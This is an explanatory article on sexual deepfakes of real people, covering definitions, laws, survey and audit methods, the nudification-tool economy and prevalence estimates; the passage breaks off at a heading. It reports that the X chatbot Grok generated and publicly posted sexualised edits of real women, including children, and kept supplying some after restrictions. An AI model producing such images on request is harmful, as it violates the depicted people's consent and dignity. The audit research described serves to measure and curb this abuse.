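# Sexual deepfakes of real people: spread, public attitudes, ethics and harms

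## What sexual deepfakes are and how they are studied

A sexual deepfake is an image or video, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that shows a real, identifiable person naked or in a sexual way without that person's consent. It is a form of image-based sexual abuse, the wider term for making, taking, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or fake. Most people depicted are women. Some are celebrities or politicians, and others are private individuals the maker may know.

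Mohlin (2025) recounts a fairly typical New York case in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*. A young man copied photographs of former classmates from their social media accounts, put their faces into pornographic videos and posted the results with the women's full names, addresses and phone numbers. The women discovered the videos between 2019 and 2021. New York then had no criminal law against such images of adults, and prosecutors could charge him only because they found one video of an underage victim.

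### The word and the first ban

The word "deepfake" combines "fake" with "deep learning", the branch of machine learning behind the technique. It comes from the username of a Reddit user, "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted videos that put the faces of female celebrities on the bodies of pornographic performers, as Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) describe in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. Journalists found the videos that December, and admirers set up a forum for them, r/deepfakes. The forum had almost 90,000 subscribers when Reddit closed it on 7 February 2018, according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018).

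Reddit's new rule covered sexual images created or posted without permission, including images "that have been faked", according to SlashGear's *Reddit Bans "Involuntary Porn" Made With Artificial Intelligence*. Vice reported that Reddit used the same rule to close older forums whose members had for years pasted celebrities' faces onto performers with ordinary photo-editing software. It left open some offshoots of r/deepfakes that kept to non-sexual videos. Which forums survived therefore depended on sexual content and lack of permission rather than the use of AI. Most later definitions use the same two criteria.

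### The parts of the definition

The person must be real and identifiable, so a generated nude of someone who does not exist does not count. Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a U.S. federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, a person can be identifiable without being named if the image shows their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. The body in a deepfake may belong to someone else or to nobody, but the philosopher Claire Benn, in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, distinguishes two senses in which a picture can be "of" someone and argues that both can hold for a deepfake.

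Definitions of "sexual" vary more. *Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a common definition of intimate imagery, which covers people who are naked, show their genitals, engage in sexual activity or poses, or wear underwear in compromising positions.

People make deepfakes with AI, and "shallowfakes" or "cheapfakes" with ordinary editing software. The difference may not matter to the person depicted, and Umbach and colleagues use one term for both kinds and a narrower one for images made with AI. Mohlin shows that American criminal statutes that specify the technology also have problems. Delaware's statute names one early family of models and adds "other digital technology", which a court might read as excluding simple photo editing. Iowa and Virginia require that the maker used a picture of the victim, whereas New York requires a picture of somebody else or a computer-generated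 one. Mohlin prefers the Florida and Minnesota statutes, which describe the finished image: a recognisable person with nude body parts that are another's or computer-generated, or in a sexual act that never took place.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud or coercion. Consent applies to particular acts, so agreeing to the creation of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication.

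### Why consent and not falsity

Early research treated deepfakes mainly as a problem of deception. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, traces how philosophers came to see the central wrong as creating and circulating sexual images of a person without their consent. On this view, the wrong remains even when every viewer knows the image is fabricated. Mahr gives the example of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. A fabricated video of her that circulated in 2018 set off a wave of sexual abuse and rape threats, even though few people believed it was real.

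A definition based on falsity would also misclassify some cases. A performer who licenses her likeness for a computer-generated sex scene appears in something false, but nobody has wronged her by making it. If the definition required deception, it would exclude crude or absurd fakes that fool no one, even when the woman shown never consented. The TAKE IT DOWN Act nonetheless covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image.

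People object to the word "pornography" for the same reason. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that activists reject "deepfake pornography" because the second word "falsely implies consent and legitimacy". In *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, the legal scholars McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) add that people depicted struggle to name what happened to them when the usual label suggests sexual gratification. McGlynn and Toparlak also dislike "fake", since the images feel real to those people, and prefer "sexual digital forgeries".

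In FIPA's *Addressing deepfake porn doesn’t require new criminal laws*, a criminologist keeps the older phrase "deepfake porn" and objects to the push to "conflate deepfake porn with misogyny and sexual harm". This objection has some force for research, because a term that includes "abuse" partly assumes harm before anyone has measured it. Defining the images by lack of consent leaves open how wrong each act is and how much harm it does.

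Researchers have not settled on a single term for sexual deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) lists more than half a dozen in current academic use. Some are limited to explicit images and others cover anything intimate, so two studies with similar titles may have counted different things. Terms for the people shown also vary. According to *Traces of Abuse* (2026), criminologists traditionally write "victim", while support organisations adopted "survivor" and "victim-survivor". "Person depicted" is neutral and also fits someone who has never learned that the image exists.

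### Three technical kinds

In a face swap, software replaces the face in an existing picture or video with the target's face. Sexual deepfakes were made this way in 2017. Early versions took skill and many photographs of the target, and the results were uneven. In a sexual face swap, the performer whose body appears in the original usually has not consented either.

A fake nude is made from one ordinary photograph of a clothed person. A nudification tool (an app, website or bot) replaces the clothing with an invented body, which is a statistical guess based on its training images. Ding and colleagues note that one early app, from 2019, could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. The user needs no technical knowledge and waits minutes at most.

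General image generators produce or edit pictures of any kind from written instructions. Sexual images are one of their many uses, and the developer may forbid them. The edits are often partial. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined images from a chatbot built into the platform X and found requests to change an outfit, a pose or the transparency of a fabric, as well as requests for nudity. Partial edits make it less clear what counts as a sexual deepfake, a problem that face swaps into pornographic videos did not raise.

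### Making, sharing, threatening and viewing

Making, sharing, threatening and viewing need separate treatment. Making means producing an image, even if nobody else sees it. Sharing means giving it to others. The College of Policing, in its guidance for police in England and Wales, counts showing an image to one other person and leaving it where someone will find it as sharing. Threatening means warning the person depicted that one will make or share an image, often to extract money or further images. Viewing means looking at or searching for an image that someone else made.

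Some researchers divide the acts more finely. Brigham and colleagues asked separately about creating a video, sharing it privately, posting it publicly, passing it on after receiving it, and seeking it out. McGlynn and Toparlak add soliciting, which is asking another person to make the image.

The law may cover some of these acts and not others. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publishing a fake of an adult with up to two years in prison and threatening to publish one with up to 18 months, but its criminal provisions on adults do not cover making or viewing one. In England and Wales, making an intimate image without consent has itself been an offence since February 2026, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Making and sharing can also happen in a single step. Fontana and colleagues point out that when a chatbot answers in a public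 thread, the image is posted publicly, so a user who makes it has also shared it.

### Where the boundary is disputed

Suppose a man takes a colleague's portrait from the company website and has an image generator replace her suit with a bikini. In England and Wales, the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* covers images in which a person's genitals, buttocks or breasts are "covered only with underwear". Clare McGlynn warned in an interview with Big Issue that such definitions include underwear and nudity but not bikinis. A writer in the New Statesman (2026) read the law the same way, but added that it can cover a bikini image if the scene is clearly sexual. The man's legal position may therefore depend on whether he chose swimwear or underwear, even if the two show the same amount of skin. Fontana and colleagues, however, included changes into swimwear as one of their categories and found them in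 5.2% of the cases they confirmed.

Suppose a student puts a singer's face into a sex video and prints "AI-generated, this never happened" across every frame. In Louisiana, a video with a clear label that stays visible throughout does not meet the statutory definition of a deepfake. Under Florida's statute, a disclaimer is no defence. The federal Act does not mention labels, but Mohlin thinks it would probably allow the defence, because its drafters copied their definition from an earlier bill and dropped the clause that ruled the defence out. If the test is lack of consent, the label makes no difference, because the singer has still not agreed.

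Satire is a harder case for that test. If an illustrator uses an AI tool to draw a prime minister naked on a throne for a magazine cover, the definition, read literally, covers the drawing because it shows a real, recognisable person naked without his consent. Mohlin finds the same problem in Indiana's broadly worded statute, which would have applied to a well-known 1984 cartoon of Henry Kissinger had the artist drawn it digitally. Mohlin argues that being mocked in this way is a different kind of injury from sexual exploitation. Lawmakers can make exceptions for such cases. The federal Act, for instance, excludes depictions that are a matter of public concern.

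### Four kinds of evidence

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that harms from AI-generated content, including intimate images made without consent, are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Researchers have four main ways of gathering such data.

Researchers usually use surveys to estimate prevalence, the share of a population that has had an experience. In mid-2023, Umbach and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries. They drew participants from an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, and used quotas and weights so that each national sample resembled the population in age, gender and region. Such a survey allows comparisons between countries and between women and men, but it can miss cases because people can't report images they have never discovered,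 and those who make them have reason to keep quiet. Respondents could also answer "prefer not to say". When an experience is rare, a handful of careless answers can change the estimate, since 2% of a national sample of 1,600 is only 32 people. The survey's wording focused on face swaps, so its figures may not apply to fake nudes. A single survey also can't show that an image caused the distress of a person who reports both.

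Interviews can show how events unfolded and how people understood them in ways a questionnaire cannot. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn and colleagues, 2025) draws on accounts from both people who had made or shared sexual deepfakes and people depicted in them. Interviews can reveal motives and harms that survey designers had not thought to ask about, but they cannot show how common these are. Participants are few and they volunteer, often through support services or appeals, so people who were badly hurt may be more likely to take part than those who were little affected. Many interview studies also cover image-based sexual abuse in general, where most of the images may be real.

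In a content audit, researchers count what they can find on websites or platforms, so the result does not rely on anyone's memory or candour. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with the chatbot and ran an AI model over the roughly 50,000 in which the chatbot had produced a retrievable image. The model flagged 2,643 cases in which a user had requested and received a sexual image of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, so the automatic count alone would have been about 70% too high. Three annotators who labelled the same 200 conversations agreed substantially but not fully, differing over whether an image was intimate and whether the person in it was real.

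Audits have trouble measuring consent because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the photograph, which might indicate consent if the claim was true. In the other 1,469, the user wrote about someone else, and the researchers treat those as probably non-consensual. Audits also miss whatever people make and keep in private, and their counts of images or conversations don't show how many people are involved.

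In a vignette study, people judge short invented cases whose details the researchers vary. Brigham and colleagues asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The cases varied the maker (a partner or a stranger), the content (a sexual act, a sport or the respondent saying something) and the purpose (harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure). This gave 18 cases, six of them sexual deepfakes in the strict sense. Each respondent received three at random and rated how acceptable each act would be, from making the video to seeking it out. Because the cases were assigned randomly, a consistent difference in ratings suggests that the changed detail affected people's judgments, which interviews and audits can't show in the same way. But the ratings are opinions about imagined events, and respondents may give answers they think are respectable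 or may behave differently in real life. The sample is also small, with only about 50 ratings per case.

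## How the images are made and spread

Until recently, a person who wanted to make and share a sexual deepfake had to get a capable tool and a photograph of the target, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. Fontana and colleagues point out that each step was an obstacle, as was the gap between making an image and posting it. Since 2017, it has become much easier to get tools and photographs and to generate images. In December 2025, a chatbot on the platform X also closed the gap between making an image and posting it.

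### Getting a tool

In 2017, people made sexual deepfakes with face-swap software, which they had to install and train on pictures of the target. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) note in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that few people had the technical skill to do this. By the end of the decade, an app that undressed women in ordinary photographs had more than 95,000 active users, according to Ding and colleagues. The larger change came in 2023, when, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, general-purpose image models allowed anyone with an internet connection to target any woman from a single photograph.

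Nudification websites let users run these models by uploading a photograph. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 of these sites in July 2024. They went through each site as a new customer would, from the landing page to closing an account, and recorded what it offered. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs, so they could report only what the sites advertised. Nineteen of the 20 specialised in undressing women. Nine also offered to place the person in a sexual act, and five to change the person's clothes. Half of the sites' terms of service required users to have the consent of the person in the photograph, but only seven sites mentioned consent anywhere a user would normally see it.

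Websites that turn an uploaded photograph of a real person into a sexual image have a large audience. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London, counts 181 of them, with about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Only two of the 163 that British users could open checked the user's age. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counts almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found 24 million visitors to 34 services in September 2023. These figures don't show a trend, because each count used a different list of sites. They probably also overstate the number of people who make images, since someone who tries three sites may be counted three times and some visitors leave without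 making anything.

People can also make these images with phone apps. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. People had downloaded these apps 705 million times, though that figure counts every download, whatever the app was used for. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. ISD could still find such apps easily in March 2026, but the same searches no longer turned them up in June.

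Most of the websites make money by selling credits. A new user typically gets one to five free images, then pays $0.10 to $0.50 for each additional image or subscribes for about $10 to $20 a month, according to ISD. Many sites also pay commissions of up to 50% to people who bring in customers, according to a preview of a paper by Gibson's team for USENIX, a computing association. Five of the 20 sites the team studied let their highest-paying customers connect other software to the service, so those customers can open spin-off sites without building any AI. The sites often display the logos of well-known card companies. But when ISD followed the payment process on 28 sites, it found card payments that went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which may make it hard for a card company to tell what the customer bought.

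A nudification site therefore depends on many businesses that have nothing to do with sexual images. Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to map the technologies involved, and sorted them into 11 categories with five roles:

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; AI models; the websites, apps and chatbots through which people use the models |
| Distribution | Channels for posting images, such as social media platforms and dedicated sites |
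| Discovery | Communities of deepfake makers; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores |
| Infrastructure | Platforms where developers share code and models; hosting, domain-name and sign-in services |
| Payment | Card companies, other payment processors and cryptocurrencies |

Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudification sites, which found that two large internet companies provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that visitors could sign in to 53 with a Google account. The map identifies the parts but doesn't show how much each one contributes. Ding and colleagues know of no study that identifies which models nudification sites run.

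People with more skill can avoid the websites and run an open model, which anyone can download, on their own computer. They can then add a small file that adapts the model to one person. The file is made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra parameters on pictures of that person and leaves the original model unchanged. With the file loaded, the model can generate images of the person in scenes the user describes.

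In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 downloadable models tagged "celebrity" on one large repository. Users downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. According to online guides, making one takes about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a powerful consumer graphics card. Hawkins and colleagues also examined two popular model families more closely and identified 2,083 models of real people by hand, 96% of which depicted women.

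These are counts of models that can draw a real person, and many of the pictures people make with them may not be sexual. The repository banned sexual depictions of real people. Among the "celebrity" models, 14.5% also had the tag "sexy" and about 0.1% a tag for explicit content. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders hid the purpose of their models to stay within the rules. That is plausible, but nobody knows what people made with the 15 million downloads. Similarly, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that on a model-sharing site where users offer rewards for custom work, 289 requests for deepfakes targeted women and 31 targeted men, but only 24 of all the requests were explicit.

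People can also pay someone else to make the images. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 listings for explicit AI services on a mainstream freelance site, and 82.8% of them advertised features that could produce deepfakes.

### Getting a photograph

Early face swaps needed a large set of pictures of the target, so celebrities were the easiest targets because many pictures of them were online. A custom model still needs about 20 pictures, but current undressing models and video generators need only one, such as a profile picture or yearbook portrait.

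Cui and colleagues collected 41 days of posts, from January to March 2026, from a board on an anonymous image forum where users ask one another for sexual images. Using automated classifiers, they identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, of which 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities. The share was higher for videos (60.3%) than for still images (53.5%). Cui and colleagues compare the overall figure with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that the practice has spread from public figures to people in users' own social circles.

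Some of that increase must come from the choice of site, because earlier research looked at places such as MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities as targets. The non-celebrity group may also include minor online personalities whom the requester has never met, since Cui and colleagues count only traditional public figures and influencers with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as celebrities. Their classifier agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 test images. The figures still show that ordinary people make up a large share of the targets where the rules allow it and one photograph is enough.

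### Generating the image

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise that developers have added to pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written description. To make a fake nude from a photograph, it regenerates only the clothed area and leaves the face and background unchanged. A video generator animates the photograph, using it as a reference frame. The models can produce naked bodies partly because the large web collections used to train them contain pornography, including some images shared without consent.

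Videos still take more money and computing resources to make than still images. Cui and colleagues estimate that one online service charges about 17 times as much for a clip as for an image, and running a video model at home takes roughly three times the graphics memory. Even so, 34% of the sexual deepfakes they found were videos, mostly five to eight seconds long. Users shared a guide on the forum meant to cut the time for making a clip on consumer hardware from 50 minutes to five.

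The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and can refuse requests or filter results. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't see or stop what they do with it. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each item in their sample from a hobbyist forum. They attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to one family of open models and 66.5% of the videos to a single open model. The detector could not identify the source of undressing edits, and one would expect hobbyists to run their own software. Nobody has a comparable breakdown for images that people make on nudification websites and keep to themselves.

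### Makers, teachers, promoters and requesters

People who can't generate an image can ask someone else to do it or learn how. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied both routes in *It Takes a Forum*. They analysed 282,154 comments from a recurring thread on another board of the anonymous image forum, and 78,308 posts and comments from six communities about sexual AI images on a large discussion site, all from June to November 2025. They coded each post by what its author was doing. Makers share images they have generated, teachers pass on models and guides and answer technical questions, promoters advertise nudification tools, and requesters ask for images or help. Most comments on the image forum were general chat. The labels describe posts, so one person can appear in several roles.

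Teachers wrote only 1.3% of the comments on the image forum, but Medeiros and colleagues think teachers help the community grow. Of 71 named users who began posting their own images during the study, 40 had earlier interacted with a teacher. The sample is small because more than 95% of the comments were anonymous. The share is also hard to interpret without the same figure for users who never became makers. Keen newcomers probably talk to many people, including teachers, and might have learned to make images without a teacher's help.

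Promoters were more common on the discussion site. Many nudification services give free credits to users who recruit others, and two thirds of the 1,543 people who mentioned a service also posted a referral link. Most of them posted little, with an average of 2.4 posts each, so the advertising came from many occasional recruiters. Mentions of one service fell sharply when it changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel these rewards. Only one of the 3,683 posts and comments that named a service mentioned consent.

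Sixty-one named users posted a fifth of the sexual deepfakes that Cui and colleagues found, and one of these users posted 780. Some used free images to attract paying customers. Others set conditions for taking a request, such as the target's ethnicity, or asked for her name and how the requester knew her. An image posted with those details is easier to connect to the woman it shows.

The two forum studies differ on whom people request images of. Three quarters of the requests that Cui and colleagues found were for non-celebrities, while Medeiros and colleagues counted 6,098 requests for celebrities and only 190 for private individuals. Medeiros and colleagues analyzed only text, so they would have missed a request that consisted of a stranger's photograph and a few words. Users' habits also vary between boards, and users of the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied shared guides and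 models built around famous women. Neither result can be generalized to all forums.

The two studies also disagree about how often requests are answered. Cui and colleagues found that 22.6% were, while Medeiros and colleagues found that only 0.4% of image requests were. Cui and colleagues counted a request as answered if the same face appeared in any sexual deepfake in the thread, which could include images posted for another reason. Medeiros and colleagues required a reply to the request itself, so they would have missed an image that a maker posted separately. By either measure, most requests go unanswered, which gives requesters a reason to learn to make deepfakes themselves or pay a website.

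### Distributing the image

For years the best-known outlet was MrDeepFakes, which had more than 650,000 users when it shut down in May 2025. Ding and colleagues describe it as a combination of video site, technical forum and market for commissioned work. According to Cui and colleagues' summary of a 2025 paper on the market by Catherine Han and colleagues, the sellers mainly used face-swap software and charged for custom videos, and almost all the images they sold were of celebrities. Distribution stayed fairly concentrated because a site of this kind needs hosting, an audience and skilled people willing to upload.

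Images of private people circulate less widely than those of celebrities. Cui and colleagues found that deepfakes of one celebrity appeared in 38 threads, while those of non-celebrities rarely appeared outside their original thread. Users also exchange images through file-hosting services and invitation-only groups. Medeiros and colleagues saw experienced members move material into encrypted chats when they thought it was too extreme for a public thread or hoped to reduce their legal risk.

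### Grok and the merging of the four steps

xAI, one of Elon Musk's companies, makes the chatbot Grok and built it into X in December 2024. Users can call on Grok in public conversations, and it answers in the same thread. In December 2025 xAI added image editing, which let a user reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to change what she was wearing. Grok generated the edited picture and posted it in the thread, where her followers could see it. The user didn't need special software or a separate website, and didn't have to take another step to publish the picture.

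Some makers of sexual deepfakes knew about Grok before the December release. It accounted for 12.9% of mentions of AI models in the image-forum comments that Medeiros and colleagues collected between June and November 2025. After the release, requests became widespread. ISD searched X for posts asking Grok to alter a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them from late December to 11 January. They were typically replies to pictures that women had posted themselves, and often formed threads in which each request was cruder than the last. The count doesn't show how many of the requests Grok carried out.

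Cui and colleagues report that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated the output at 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. CCDH extrapolated this total, which works out at about 11,000 images an hour. Ding and colleagues cite a separate figure from Bloomberg of more than 6,700 an hour. The two rates are of the same order of magnitude, which gives some support to the claim that the output ran into the millions. Neither figure shows how many people were depicted, since one woman could be the subject of dozens of images.

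X first responded on 9 January 2026 by limiting image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Journalists soon reported that the limit did not cover every way of using the model. According to a later audit of 43 incidents, described by Fontana and colleagues, charging for the feature earned money from it without dealing with the risk. On 14 January X announced technical restrictions meant to stop users from editing real people into revealing clothes.

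In early 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission cited manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material. Apple also threatened to remove Grok from its app store, according to an April NBC News report cited by Ding and colleagues.

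### What Grok still produced in February and March 2026

Fontana and colleagues measured what happened after these changes. In late 2025 they had asked X for research access to its data under the Digital Services Act, but X refused, so they set up ten accounts and used them to view Grok's public replies at random times each day from 19 February to 27 March 2026. This produced an approximately random sample of 2,039,067 conversations, including 50,041 with a Grok image that the researchers could still retrieve. Using automated screening and human review, they confirmed the 1,526 cases mentioned earlier, in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok had supplied it.

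Those 1,526 cases are 3.05% of the conversations with a retrievable image, which is the better measure of how well the image tool's safeguards worked. They are about 0.07% of all conversations in the sample, which better reflects how common the abuse was in the chatbot's public use. The second share is much smaller because people mostly use Grok to ask questions and argue. The cases came from 839 people, or 4.2% of those who had asked Grok for an image. Most had a single case, but nine people accounted for a fifth of the cases.

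Many requests did not ask for nudity. The most common request, made in 60.4% of cases, was for more revealing clothes, while 42.2% asked Grok to remove clothing or otherwise increase nudity. Three quarters of the cases combined two or more kinds of edit. Fontana and colleagues argue that a filter that detects only explicit words or naked bodies would miss many of these cases, because a request to change an outfit may seem harmless without seeing the photograph and the result.

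Most cases (85.9%) targeted one person. Of the target entries, 80.9% were feminine-presenting and 22.7% were private individuals. Someone targeted in 20 conversations counts as 20 entries. The gender figure is reliable because the AI model that assigned the labels matched human judgment 99.5% of the time in a test. For a person's public role, the model matched human judgment only 52% of the time, and it often confused private individuals with people who post content for an audience. Fontana and colleagues consider 22.7% a conservative estimate because some private individuals may have been placed in other categories, but the opposite mistake is also possible.

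These 1,526 cases in 37 days can't be compared directly with CCDH's 3 million images in 11 days, so the lower figure isn't evidence that X had nearly solved the problem. CCDH estimated a total for the whole platform, while Fontana and colleagues counted cases in a sample, and nobody outside the company knows what fraction of Grok's conversations the sample contained. CCDH also counted all sexualised images, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted conversations, which may include several images, and required an explicit request, a real person and an image that fulfilled the request. CCDH's estimate covers the weeks after the new feature appeared, and the later study began a month after the second set of restrictions. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable sample from before January, so they can't say whether the 3% share was a rise or a fall.

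Requests to Grok became less frequent. ISD counted about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and said the chatbot appeared to have stopped complying. But Fontana and colleagues found confirmed cases throughout their study period. On the worst day, just over 6% of the conversations in which Grok produced an image involved sexual deepfakes.

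## How many adults are depicted, and who they are

In two large surveys, 2.2% and 7% of adults said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of them. Men reported this more often than women in both surveys, but almost everyone shown in the sexual deepfakes on public websites is a woman.

### The ten-country survey

Umbach and colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2023 in Australia, Mexico, South Korea, the United States and six European countries. The polling company YouGov supplied at least 1,600 adults per country and removed bots and people who answered implausibly fast.

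The survey covered image-based sexual abuse in general. Respondents first said whether anyone had made, shared or threatened to share an intimate image of them without permission since they turned 18. Those who reported a digitally altered image then said whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. Only people who answered "yes" to that last question count towards the 2.2%. Someone whose photograph had been put through a nudification tool would not count, because the result was a still image. Someone who didn't know how the video was made would not count either, and 72% of respondents had never heard of deepfake pornography or knew only the phrase.

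The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in who was sampled, runs from 1.8% to 2.6%. Among respondents, 1.2% said someone had made a deepfake video of them, 1.3% that someone had posted or sent one, and 1.2% that someone had threatened to. These add up to more than 2.2% because some people reported more than one act. Rates were highest in Australia (3.7%), South Korea (3.1%) and Mexico (2.9%). The overall figure weights countries by population, so the United States affects it far more than Denmark does.

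Later publications often describe the 2.2% too broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as the share of people who said someone had "generated" intimate images of them, but the figure for that act alone is 1.2%. Döring and Le (2026) apply it to all AI-generated intimate images, although the survey counted only videos.

In the same survey, 22.6% of respondents reported image-based sexual abuse of any kind, according to *Traces of Abuse*, so about one in ten of those people reported a deepfake video. Image-based sexual abuse overall was more common among people under 35 (33%) and LGBTQ+ people (38.5%).

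### The three-country survey

The higher figure comes from a survey of Australia, Britain and the United States published in November 2026. RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* describes the project behind the survey, a Google-funded collaboration between three Australian universities and Google's Trust & Safety research team. Nicola Henry of RMIT and Rebecca Umbach of Google worked on both this survey and the ten-country one, so the two are not fully independent.

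The market research company Sago recruited the sample of 7,231 people, about 2,400 from each country, from its online panels, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. The researchers chose the three countries because of evidence that they had a lot of "deepfake porn" traffic, so the results may overstate the rate elsewhere. The questions were broader than those in the ten-country survey. For example, the researchers asked people whether they had shared a fake or altered "nude/sexual image (photo or video)".

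Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% of respondents said that since they turned 18, someone had used AI to make or alter an intimate image of them without consent, shared such an image, or threatened to release one. The rate was 10.2% among men and 3.8% among women. The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026) reports that it was also higher among younger people, people with disabilities and people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds.

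### Why the rates run from about 2% to 14%

Australia took part in both surveys, and its rate rose from 3.7% to 7.7%. Nudification tools spread widely after the first survey, so some of the increase may be real. But the researchers also changed the question from deepfake videos to AI-made intimate images in general, and switched to a different company's panel. Either change alone could have raised the rate.

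The highest published rate, 14.1%, is older than both. Flynn, Powell and colleagues reported it in a 2022 article, *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse*, which covered the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. They counted sexual images altered digitally by any means, including crude paste-ups made with ordinary editing software.

| Survey | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
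| Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2022 | Any digitally altered sexual image | 14.1% |
| RMIT and Google, 2026 | An intimate image made or altered with AI | 7% |
| Umbach and colleagues | A deepfake video | 2.2% |

All three surveys count making, sharing and threatening, and the rate falls as the definition of the image narrows.

Differences between samples matter too, but probably less. In *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*, Powell, Scott and colleagues (2022) surveyed 6,109 people in the same three countries as Flynn's team. They found that 37.7% had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse since age 16. That is 1.7 times the 22.6% in the ten-country survey, whereas the 14.1% from Flynn's team is more than six times the ten-country survey's 2.2%. If the countries, panel and starting age were the main causes, we would expect the two ratios to be closer.

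### False answers and missing ones

Wrong answers can greatly distort a survey of a rare experience. Suppose, for illustration, that a survey reaches 1,000 people, and 20 of them (2%) have been targets of a sexual deepfake and say so. Of the other 980, 3% also answer yes because they misread the question, rushed or thought it was funny, which adds about 29 people. The measured rate would then be 4.9%, more than twice the true one, and about 60% of the people who said yes would never have been targets. The same 3% would matter little if the experience were common. If 400 of the 1,000 people had had it and said so, only 18 of the 418 yes answers would be false.

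Such errors can't have been as common in the ten-country survey, since only 2.2% of its respondents said yes. A careless respondent also had to give several particular answers in a row to be counted. Even so, a false-yes rate of 1% would account for almost half of the reported cases. The error could be larger in the three-country survey, given its 7% figure.

Surveys can also undercount, because people can't report an image they don't know about. Henry told The Queenslander that the true scale may be greater for this reason. Umbach and colleagues point out that someone who makes an image for sexual pleasure, or to practise with the software, has little reason to tell the person in it, and that closed groups may share images without that person finding out. Some people who do know may also avoid the survey. In the ten-country survey, between 71% and 89% of those who qualified in each country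 finished it, and Umbach and colleagues suspect that some people dropped out because of their own experiences.

These two errors can partly cancel out, leaving a plausible total that counts the wrong people. Suppose only 10 of the 20 targets in the invented example know about the image. The survey would then give a rate of about 3.9%, still nearly double the true rate. But it would miss half of the targets, and three quarters of the people it counted would never have been targets.

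### The 96%, 98% and 99% figures

Articles about sexual deepfakes often include the claim that 96% or 98% of deepfakes are pornographic, or that 99% of victims are women. These figures come from two company reports based on counts of online videos.

In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection, reported in *The State of Deepfakes* that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic. The people whose faces appeared in videos on the dedicated pornography sites were all women, mostly actors and musicians. In 2023 Home Security Heroes, a consumer-security website, repeated the exercise and reported that 98% of deepfake videos were pornographic and that 99% of the people shown in the pornographic ones were women.

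The 96% and 98% figures describe videos, not the sex of the people in them. Researchers sometimes merge these figures with the finding about sex. Umbach and colleagues, for example, cite the 2019 report for the claim that an estimated 96% of deepfake videos online are sexualised images of women actors and musicians. The 99% figure does describe sex, but only for people in videos posted where a company could find them. It leaves out still images, private chats, files on people's own devices and threats that were never carried out. The largest site of that period also allowed only celebrities as targets, and its users mostly wanted pornography featuring women.

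In the more recent counts of downloadable models and public Grok conversations, most of the people depicted were again women. Men made up a larger minority on Grok, perhaps because it is a general tool and many of its users would never visit a deepfake site.

None of these counts includes the performers whose bodies appear in face swaps. Döring and Le call them a second type of victim and note that research has largely ignored them.

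### Members of parliament

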